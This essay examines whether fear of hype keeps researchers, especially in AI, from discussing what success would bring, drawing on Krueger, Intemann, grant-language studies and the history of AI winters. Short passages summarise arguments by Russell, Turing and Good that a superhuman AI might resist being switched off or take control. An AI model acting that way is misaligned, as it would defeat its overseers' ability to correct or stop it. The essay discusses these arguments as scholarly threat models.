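# Fear of hype as a reason researchers stay silent about the consequences of success

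## What does it mean to stay silent about success for fear of hype?

Researchers differ in how willingly they discuss what would follow if their field achieved its long-term aims. Fear of hype is one proposed explanation for why some are reluctant. A researcher who speaks of large future effects, good or bad, may seem to promise more than the field can deliver, and may lose credibility, funding or public support. This explanation comes up most often in artificial intelligence (AI), but versions of it also appear in nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

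David Krueger's *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), a comment piece in New Scientist, briefly describes this silence in AI research. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had assumed that AI researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about human extinction, but after ten years in the field concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking "what if we succeed at replicating human intelligence?" and narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their concerns as science fiction, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

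The account needs some care. Krueger began graduate work in AI in 2013, after the years in which researchers supposedly stopped asking, so he inferred that history from the result he saw. He also has a stake in the argument. The author note in his *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes him as a professor in Montreal and the founding head of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI. And at least some researchers have since broken the silence he described. By September 2026, a former Google DeepMind employee was the latest AI researcher to warn publicly that the technology could kill everyone, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

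Krueger said that disappointment had narrowed researchers' ambitions, which is not quite the same as saying that they were afraid. Someone who has given up on human-level AI isn't suppressing anything by not discussing its effects. Whether fear is involved depends on what one means by hype, success and silence.

### Hype

In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of some piece of science, or of the evidence for those benefits, which hides risks or invites conclusions that the evidence does not warrant. Intemann argues that exaggeration alone is too broad a definition, since virtually every scientific claim goes beyond the evidence for it, including generalizations and forecasts of what a drug or a machine will achieve. Hype need not involve a false statement. One of Intemann's cases is the press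 coverage of a stem-cell trial in stroke patients. The trial had eighteen patients and its design could test only safety, yet a Washington Post headline in 2016 described the researchers as "stunned" by an experiment that helped a patient walk.

On this account, whether an exaggeration is inappropriate is partly a matter of values. It depends on the purpose of the communication. Enthusiasm is more appropriate in a grant proposal, which other experts will read, than in a statement to the public. It also depends on how much evidence is enough, given how harmful a mistake would be.

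Intemann's definition of hype covers only promises. Intemann calls exaggerated danger "alarmism" because it is meant to produce caution or fear rather than enthusiasm. Other scholars, including Timothy Caulfield and Peter Weingart, count both as hype. Weingart's example is a 1995 newswire story which reported that a common class of blood-pressure drugs might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. The story left out that the danger was mainly to patients who already had heart disease, and some readers stopped taking their medicine. Intemann grants that hype and alarmism have similar effects, since both can mislead people and reduce their trust in scientists.

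The wider sense of "hype" is better for studying silence. It covers any claim about a field's results or prospects that goes beyond the evidence, whether the claim predicts benefit or harm. This sense is better because a warning about success also contains a forecast of success. Nobody can warn that human-level AI might escape control without implying that human-level AI is possible, and a skeptical colleague may well notice the forecast first. How much a claim exaggerates is separate from whether it predicts benefit or harm. *The hype effect*, a study of AI news, varied the two independently by showing each of 622 participants in the United States one of ten video segments, which differed in how much hype they contained and in whether the outcome they portrayed was good or bad.

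The wider usage lets people dismiss any unwelcome forecast as "hype". In 1998 the reproductive biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of her control mice were deteriorating, and traced the damage to bisphenol A leaching from plastic cages and bottles. Hunt warned the public on limited evidence, partly out of concern for babies who drank from bottles made with the same chemical, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann argued that whether they were right depends on how much evidence one should demand before warning of grave harm to infants. If so, being accurate is not enough to protect a researcher from the charge, because it depends partly on a standard of proof over which reasonable people differ. A cautious researcher who knows this has some reason to say nothing.

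### Success

The consequences of success are what would follow if a field achieved its stated aims, as distinct from the harms of its present products or its failures. A hiring program that discriminates against some applicants is a present harm of AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a consequence of success in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Russell argued that AI researchers build machines to pursue a fixed objective that people specify, but people cannot specify what they want completely and correctly. A machine of superhuman ability, operating on a global scale, would therefore pursue an objective that leaves out things people value, and it would resist being switched off because it could not reach its objective while off. The catastrophe would come from the machine working as designed. Russell complained that huge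 resources were going into more capable systems "with very little thought devoted to what happens if we succeed", and compared this to moving the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

Synthetic biologists hope to make the design of organisms a routine kind of engineering, with standard parts and predictable results. If they succeed, many more people could make useful microbes, but also dangerous ones. This risk comes from success, unlike the accidental escape of a strain from a badly run laboratory, which could happen even in a field that never reached its aims. Brain researchers face a similar problem with neural organoids, small three-dimensional tissues that scientists grow from human stem cells and that reproduce some features of the brain. The more closely an organoid resembles a brain, the more useful it is for studying disease. But if the resemblance were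 close enough, the tissue might be able to feel something, and experiments on it would then need the kind of justification that experiments on animals need.

These questions are awkward to raise because they grow out of the research aims themselves. Asking whether an organoid could suffer implies that it resembles a brain, when it may be nowhere near that.

### Silence

Researchers may be silent about the consequences of success because they have never thought about them, or because they have but prefer not to speak. Others may speak only to reassure. Krueger's later memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, contains cases of all three.

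When Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013, he expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or would not really have thought about it. Mostly they had not thought about it. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all. The subject can hardly have been taboo, since a labmate raised it; people had just not pursued it. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalled that by about 2016 the mockery had largely given way to politeness. Strangers at conferences would hear that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, call it cool, and then describe their own work on computer vision. That looks more like indifference, or perhaps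 embarrassment, than a concern people were struggling to keep to themselves.

Krueger did keep a concern to himself for a while, "laying low" at the start of his degree because he was unsure how others would react. This is self-censorship in the proper sense, because it means withholding a view one holds, or a topic one would study, for fear of the reaction one expects. But judging by what happened when he spoke up, the reaction he had to fear was that colleagues would think him mad, and nobody seems to have accused him of overpromising.

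Reassurance is harder to classify. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the risk in the newspapers, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play it down. According to *Diary of a Doomer* he attributed the concerns to people who "read too much science fiction". Public reassurance amounts to silence only if the speaker is holding back a doubt or has never examined the question; otherwise it is ordinary disagreement. Krueger's own evidence suggests that Bengio disagreed. Bengio wrote 11 of the 66 replies in the email debate that followed, and argued in person that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. The argument is weak, but people seldom go to such trouble for a view they do not hold. (Bengio later changed his mind and became a prominent advocate of addressing the risk.)

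An odder kind of reassurance is to deny that the field can reach its goal. Russell quoted a report in which AI100, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Russell suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack. A researcher who feared hype might have written the same sentence, as might one who sincerely thought superhuman machines impossible.

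### Two fears

Fear of hype can mean fear of promising too much and disappointing funders, or fear of naming a danger and alarming the public, which could lead to protest or restrictive laws. The history of AI gives researchers grounds for the first fear. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a New Scientist report on the field, recounts how money and corporate interest disappeared in the "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, after the field had fallen short of great expectations.

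Fear of overpromising and fear of public alarm should lead researchers to stay silent about different things. A researcher who fears overpromising has reason to avoid every grand forecast, whether of curing cancer or of ending the world. A researcher who fears public alarm has reason to avoid only the dangers, and may still promise cures. What silent researchers say about benefits can therefore help distinguish the two fears. A scientist who promises to transform medicine but calls all talk of risk premature is not afraid of hype in general. Checking for this matters all the more because, as Intemann noted, a field may need to generate excitement to secure its resources.

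### The question before 1970

The question researchers were neglecting in 2012 was an old one. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised it in a 1951 talk, which Muehlhauser (2012) excerpted in a timeline of early statements. Turing argued that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He expected great opposition to building such machines, particularly from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He had also considered and rejected keeping quiet. In 1950, after predicting that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, he added that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs" (reproduced on organism.earth).

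Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how the worry could come true in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started with checkers programs that learned from their past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. It also worked faster than people could follow, so they might understand what it was doing too late for that understanding to be useful. Wiener concluded that if people could not intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they had put into the machine was the one they really desired. A factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before anyone stopped it. A machine trained on a badly designed war game might choose a strategy that won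 on points but destroyed the country.

Wiener complained that many members of the public had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they mistakenly assumed that a machine could only produce what someone had put into it. He did not blame fear of looking foolish. He thought scientists had a duty to "exert the full strength of our imagination" in examining where new powers might lead.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described both the promise and the danger of such a machine. He opened by declaring that human survival depended on building one early. In a famous passage, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.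 He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that this point was made "so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

Good's 1965 remark on the silence is a problem for the simplest version of Krueger's history, because AI's first winter didn't come until the 1970s. Perhaps researchers took up the question after Good wrote and dropped it when funding fell, or perhaps most of them had never asked it, in which case the winter didn't make them stop. Turing, Wiener and Good had raised the question in print, but that doesn't show that the field once discussed it.

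### What the explanation requires

Fear of hype explains a researcher's silence only if the researcher has a concern, withholds it, and would voice it if the fear were gone. A lack of published statements establishes none of this. Private letters or anonymous surveys might reveal the concern, and a gap between what people say in private and in public would show that they are withholding it. The reason is the hardest to establish, because people who keep quiet to please an employer or avoid ridicule leave the same gap. Establishing it requires the researchers' own testimony, or a comparison between those who have funding to lose and those who do not.

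Most of the colleagues whom Krueger met in 2013 do not fit this description, because they had no concern to withhold. But fear of hype could still have produced their silence more slowly. Older researchers, hurt by earlier promises that went unmet, might have avoided the subject and taught their students to think it unserious. The students would then have said nothing about it, even though they were not afraid of anything. If so, the teachers must have held the concern and suppressed it, and the evidence has to come from the decades before 2012.

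## How could fear of hype keep researchers quiet?

A researcher who believes that success in the field could be dangerous may hesitate to tell colleagues. The warning implies that the field may succeed, so skeptical colleagues may hear it as a boast that the work is important enough to threaten the world. A researcher who fears that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, will arrive soon shares that expectation with people raising money to build it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, described the expectation as perhaps the most widespread belief about AI that lacks a scientific basis.

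The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, argued that people who warn of catastrophic new risks are unwelcome because they sound like doomsayers and because they have to speculate from scarce data, which gives them a reputation for unconventional views. Price, who helped found a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, also described a "reputation trap", a subject so disreputable that anyone who takes it seriously loses standing too. His main example was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. Most physicists rejected it after 1989, and Price thought they had since ignored new results for fear of damaging their own reputations.

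Cold fusion is an awkward example, because a bad reputation can also keep scientists from wasting time on a bad idea. The center admitted in its own funding application that far more fringe proposals have failed than have later won acceptance. Price replies that recognition of a good idea can usually wait, but a delay in recognizing a catastrophic risk could be extremely harmful.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

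Some invented numbers illustrate how a researcher might decide whether to warn of a danger. Suppose the researcher gains credit worth 10 if the warning proves right, suffers a penalty worth 5 if it proves a false alarm, and gets neither by staying silent. If *p* is the chance of being right, speaking is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one third. For a researcher who puts the chance at 10%, speaking brings an expected gain of 1 and an expected loss of 4.5, for a net loss of 3.5.

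This calculation leaves out the size of the harm. A 10% chance of human extinction and a 10% chance of a minor accident both give −3.5, though people would much rather be warned about the first. A timely warning would help everyone, but the researcher would get only a tiny share of that benefit and would bear the whole penalty for a false alarm. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good and expect people to supply too little of it.

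This conclusion holds only for researchers who consider nothing but their careers. Anyone who also cares about the harm will count it too, and a large enough harm outweighs a penalty of 5. But in some ways the numbers are too favorable to speaking. A warning about distant success may take decades to come true, and the person who gave it may have retired by then. If the danger is extinction, nobody will be left to give credit, and if people avert the disaster because of the warning, the warning may look like a false alarm. Colleagues also may not wait to see who was right. If the researcher suffers the penalty of 5 at once, whatever happens later, speaking benefits their career only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

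Researchers stay quiet because of the penalty they expect, which may be larger than the real one. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) collected responses to hypothetical scenarios from 281 published scientists. The scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a reputation, and admitting the error did less harm than refusing to. If the true penalty for a false alarm were 1 rather than 5, the threshold for speaking would fall to about 9%, and the researcher who saw a 10% chance of danger would do slightly better by speaking. But *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites studies suggesting that scientists' worries about failed replications may be well founded. Neither result can settle how harshly colleagues would treat a mistaken warning, because a failed replication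 is a more ordinary event in science than a prediction of catastrophe.

Climate science has a better-documented case. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, NASA climate scientist Hansen (2007) described what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 Mercer suggested that burning fossil fuels could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise sea levels by several meters. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer's suggestion alarmist as more authoritative, and he had the impression that those who played down the dangers got research funding more easily. After Hansen's own 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticized parts of the paper at a workshop.

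This is the testimony of someone who lost money, and the department may have had honest scientific objections. Hansen also said he could not see how to prove that scientists were holding back. The case is missing part of the mechanism too, because Mercer was predicting the collapse of an ice sheet, and nobody could have taken that for a boast about his field. An AI researcher who warns about superhuman machines could be accused of both alarmism and boasting.

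### What colleagues can learn from silence

When worried researchers keep quiet, their colleagues lose evidence of how common the worry is. Imagine a field of 100 researchers in which 50 are worried and the other 50 never give warnings. If 90% of the worried researchers speak up, 45 people speak and 55 stay silent. Only 5 of those 55 are worried, or about 9%, so silence is good evidence that a researcher isn't worried. If only 20% of the worried researchers speak up, 10 people speak and 90 stay silent, of whom 40 are worried, or about 44%. Colleagues would have guessed 50% before hearing anything, so they learn almost nothing from a researcher's silence in this case.

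People underestimate how many researchers are worried when they assume researchers speak more openly than they do. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers are worried, but only 10 of them say so. An observer who hears those 10 warnings and assumes that 90% of worried researchers speak up will conclude that only about 11 are worried.

The worried researchers can make this mistake too. Each knows that they are staying quiet out of caution, but assumes that the others are quiet because they disagree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can sustain itself, because a researcher who thinks that 11 in 100 colleagues would sympathize will expect a worse reception than one who thinks that 50 would, and so is less likely to speak. The next person then hears even fewer warnings.

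Researchers misjudge one another's opinions. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents for their own views on controversial questions and had them predict how the whole group would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve real-world problems, and underestimated how many thought linguistic structure was important. They split almost exactly in half on the importance of AGI. But the mistakes that Michael and colleagues highlighted were about methods, which researchers debate openly, so fear need not have caused them. Enthusiasts for scaling may simply have been more vocal than other researchers.

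Scientists can also stay silent while knowing what their colleagues think. In the late 1980s Hansen told Congress that greenhouse gases had caused a period of strong warming. Participants at a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, told the journalist Richard Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Their private and public opinions differed, but this was not pluralistic ignorance, because they had guessed what most of their colleagues thought. They may not have been afraid, either. Hansen thought that reticence might come partly from the scientific method, which rewards skepticism, and a scientist who considers a claim probable but unproven might decline to announce it on principle.

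Treating silence as evidence of hidden worry would be just as wrong. If only 5 of the 100 researchers were worried and one of them spoke, 4 of the 99 silent ones would be worried, or about 4%. When worried people rarely speak, a researcher's silence barely changes the estimated chance that they are worried, whether that was 50% or 5% to begin with.

### The rewards for promising

Researchers have much clearer reasons to talk about benefits. Scholars in the sociology of expectations study how beliefs about the future affect science and technology. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) was that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad described how this happens in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy* (2004). Somebody offers a vague picture of a possible world, others work out which functions it would need, and a funded project forms around those functions.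 For instance, if a funder accepts that tiny sensors might detect cancer early, somebody has to decide how sensitive they must be, and a laboratory gets a budget to reach that target. The cycle then repeats, and with luck the gap between the promise and the technology narrows.

In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) thought that promises were especially important before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but investment has to continue. A young field therefore has to make promises before it has evidence, because it needs the money to produce that evidence. By 2006 this research was established enough for Borup, Brown and colleagues to write a journal editorial on it, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

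Borup and Konrad also described a danger of making promises. Expectations can go through cycles of hype and disappointment, in which they grow, collapse and sometimes grow again, as happened in information technology and biotechnology. Even so, they thought positive expectations outnumbered negative ones in most fields, though this was an impression given in a workshop paper, not a measurement.

Promotional language has become more common in successful grant applications. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, analyzed 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. They identified adjectives whose frequency had changed between the first year and the last, and two of them read samples of each adjective in context. They counted an adjective as hype if more than 30% of its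 uses were promotional, meaning that one could delete it or substitute a neutral word without losing information. Of the 139 adjectives that qualified, 130 had become more common. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the same adjectives also became more common in about 2.4 million journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded research.

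These figures show that successful applicants use more promotional words than they used to, but not whether the words help, because Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications for comparison. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) included rejected applications in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*. They obtained the full text of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They added 2,649 applications to the NIH and 561 to the US National Science Foundation, all from faculty at one American university. Using the same 139 adjectives, they calculated the percentage of promotional words in each proposal. The median was about 1%, or roughly one word in every four sentences.

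At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% to 21% as the share of promotional words in an application increased, after adjusting for factors including the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants. The American applications showed a similar pattern.

The result is a correlation, and better projects may be described more enthusiastically. Proposals with more promotional words did tend to be more innovative, judging by how unusually they combined earlier research. But innovativeness was not significantly associated with winning a grant, so it probably doesn't explain why the promotional proposals did better. Some words on the list, such as "experienced" and "renowned", may accurately describe strong applicants. Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms and found that most proposals then scored lower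 for positive sentiment. But a language model did the scoring, and no reviewer judged a proposal with the words removed. Promotional language plausibly helps proposals win funding, but nobody has yet done the experiment that would show it.

### Why danger and not benefit?

If researchers gain from making promises, it is puzzling that fear of hype would stop them from discussing AI's dangers but not its benefits. A forecast that AI will cure all disease goes at least as far beyond the evidence as a forecast that it will escape control.

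Part of the answer may be that researchers can be rewarded for promising a benefit before anyone knows whether it will arrive. In the earlier illustration, a researcher with a 10% chance of being right expected to lose 3.5 by speaking. Suppose the researcher forecasts a benefit, and doing so also brings in a grant worth 4, which the researcher keeps even if the forecast fails. Speaking now has an expected gain of 0.5, so the researcher has a reason to talk, even though the chance of being right and the penalty for being wrong haven't changed.

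Scientists do worry about hyping benefits. *Hype in Science Communication* (2023) reports interviews with quantum physicists in which participants said hype could lead funders to withdraw money after unmet promises and could damage the reputation of scientific institutions. One participant said hype could funnel money to the few people working on the fashionable topic and leave the rest with nothing. But these harms come later and affect the whole field, including people who promised nothing, while the grant goes to the person who made the promise. A researcher who refuses to exaggerate may lose the grant and still suffer in the backlash.

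The size of the promise also matters. The adjectives that Millar and colleagues counted mostly make modest claims. One applicant, for example, offered a "powerful new methodology" for the "accurate detection" of a type of fat molecule. Neither study of grants shows that reviewers reward forecasts of superhuman machines or the end of disease, and reviewers might find such forecasts ridiculous. A researcher who feared hype could then avoid every grand forecast, good or bad, and still describe next year's experiments as novel and robust. This would explain how researchers can fear hype and still promote their work in grant applications, and it fits Krueger's account of AI researchers who settled for specific tasks such as autonomous driving.

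Fear of overpromising cannot explain why some researchers promise a revolution but dismiss its dangers as speculation, because that fear would have stopped the promise too. Thais borrowed a different explanation from Steve Rayner, who called it the "novelty trap". Plentiful money and short deadlines encourage developers to exaggerate how fast and inventive their work is and to play down concerns about its safety, so their silence about danger comes from the desire to hype. Researchers may also be afraid of alarming the public, a fear that the sociologist Claire Marris called "synbiophobia-phobia" in the case of synthetic biology. Or they may believe what they say, since people usually enter a field because they expect it to do good. They would then talk more about its benefits than its dangers even if nobody punished them for either.

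Researchers can use alarming language and still win funding. Millar and colleagues sorted their promotional adjectives into eight groups, one of which consists mostly of words for how bad a problem is, including "alarming", "devastating" and "dire". One successful applicant wrote of a "dire need" for ways to help people keep weight off. Warnings about technology can attract money too. Price's center won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation to study extreme technological risks, and Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" to describe critics who accept a technology's inflated claims and turn them into warnings. The benefit seems to depend on whether the applicant's research would reduce the danger or create it. A scientist can gain by calling obesity an alarming problem, but has little to gain by calling his or her own project alarming, however good the evidence.

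## Did AI's past funding collapses discourage talk of success?

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every job in an organization. He expected them to match the brain's problem-solving ability within a decade. He also predicted that there would be more elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers and fewer scientists and executives as a result. The historian Thomas Haigh quoted these forecasts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, to show how badly early researchers overestimated their methods.

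Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, found that a similar prediction by Simon was less extravagant in context. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but also that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. The second claim only partly qualifies the first, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. Simon may still have meant literally that machines would be able to do any work.

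Others shared his optimism. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1962 I. J. Good guessed that machines would be solving the hardest problems of science by 1978. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32% expected them within 50. Still, most early AI papers contain no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspected that skeptics had less reason than enthusiasts to write one down.

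If funding cuts taught researchers to avoid claims about success, those claims should have become rarer after the cuts, and researchers should have cited funding as a reason. For the cuts to have silenced talk of danger too, some researchers must have discussed danger beforehand.

### Two damaging reports

Machine translation lost its funding first. During the Cold War, the US government paid for research on translating between Russian and English, and prominent scientists thought breakthroughs were imminent. According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, a panel of seven scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), concluded in 1966 that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and more expensively than people. The panel also saw no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific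 text. The government then canceled all its funding for translation projects, and research nearly stopped for more than a decade.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to survey the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists. Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work: practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and "building robots", which was supposed to connect the other two. He used "robot" for any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table.

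Lighthill found respectable, if disappointing, progress in automation and brain modeling, but called the record of general-purpose programs "wholly discouraging". He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as it stores more knowledge. For example, ten facts can form about a thousand groups, and forty can form more than a trillion.

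He made no recommendations with cost estimates, but he predicted that the robot builders would lose prestige and then money. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending AI support in all but two universities. A later overview of the report describes a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

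Lighthill held large forecasts against the field. He wrote that publicized predictions had gone beyond what most AI researchers expected, and that their failure had added to the researchers' embarrassment. In 1972 "able and respected scientists" were still writing to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. He considered such letters a good reason to compare the field's earlier predictions with its performance. A researcher who read this could reasonably have decided not to mention superhuman machines to future reviewers.

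However, the letters Lighthill described expressed hopes, and he did not object to anyone's warnings. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh accepted most of Lighthill's criticisms in one of the published replies, but also warned that automation which ignored the science of human thought would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". He evidently felt able to doubt AI's promises and worry about its effects in the same reply.

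### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh argued in Communications of the ACM that there was no AI winter from 1974 to 1980, although many accounts describe one and blame Lighthill for starting it. He cited membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when one in every eleven ACM members belonged to it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s.

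A researcher can join a society without having a grant, so Haigh's membership figures don't rule out a serious loss of money at particular laboratories. But other evidence also suggests that the field as a whole did well. In his history of the field, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications had kept up overall funding.

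Where money did disappear, disappointment with AI was only one cause. Congress prohibited the military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the main American funder of AI, from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this law to 1973, Popular Science to 1969. According to Haigh, legislators worried during the Vietnam War that the military was gaining too much power over universities. A researcher who lost a grant this way had no reason to make more modest claims, and would have done better to promise something the military could use.

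The British cuts also had a local cause. Haigh wrote that the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in the country. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, wrote more mildly that the council gave an apparently independent report a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he might have disliked Michie's work even if nobody had made extravagant predictions.

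James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that publicity about AI annoyed other departments at Edinburgh, but that they may have been more annoyed that AI staff did research while everyone else carried heavy teaching loads. In 1982 Lighthill recalled with satisfaction that after his report AI at Edinburgh had flourished "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

### The slump after expert systems

Haigh does accept that faith in AI and funding for it collapsed in the late 1980s. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), he traced the collapse to expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by following rules. Engineers built them by interviewing a specialist, writing rules, and correcting those that led to mistakes on test cases. The best-known system, XCON, began with 480 rules for configuring computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC boasted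 that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

Fear of Japanese competition brought in government money. After Japan announced an ambitious computing project, Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that the United States would fall behind without massive public investment. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising military applications such as self-driving vehicles.

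Most companies found expert systems hard to use. The programs were designed to replace experts, but companies needed new experts to maintain the rules, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of wider budget cuts. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and no AI researcher won a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, between 1995 and 2010.

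These failed promises were modest by the standards of 1960. Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks and had little to do with human-level AI. Researchers could have stopped forecasting thinking machines entirely and still lost their funding when expert systems disappointed. The slump gave them good reason to be careful about what they promised customers, but it's less obvious why it should have stopped them from asking what human-level AI would do.

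### How the memory survived

Funding cuts can influence researchers who never lost money. The cuts of the 1970s fell hardest on a few laboratories that depended on DARPA, and Haigh pointed out that their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Insiders have organized their histories of AI around changes in government funding. A student who entered the field in 1995 could therefore have learned from a supervisor that big promises lead to ruin, even if most of the field had been growing when the supervisor was young.

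Haigh thought that the story of a 1970s winter came more from online summaries than from scholarly history. If so, it may have spread too late to influence anyone in the 1980s. But some leaders of the field did remember an earlier disappointment. Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that romantic expectations might lead to great disappointment, "as happened before".

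Winston's memory of the lean years doesn't fit the theory very well, however. He recalled that researchers promised more because funding was scarce, saying "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

The lesson lasted. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who later ran AI research at Facebook, blamed AI's winters on people who had claimed things they couldn't deliver. His lesson was about promises, and he didn't extend it to warnings.

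### What cautious researchers avoided

The best early evidence of caution is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, in which the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) attacked the habits of his own field, including what he called "wishful mnemonics". Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the term as giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the names suggest. The name doesn't change how the computer runs the routine, but it may lead the programmer and readers to believe that the routine understands something. Paine (2009), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, described McDermott's aim as keeping AI credible.

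McDermott also wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He said researchers defended themselves with great dignity when critics accused them of crossing that border, but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas. He considered such unconventional research the only way to make progress. Fear of hype would also produce a gap between public and private attitudes, but McDermott did not mention any hidden worry about where the research might lead. He wanted researchers to stop making inflated claims about their programs, but he did not object to the word AI, and he was not writing about the dangers of success.

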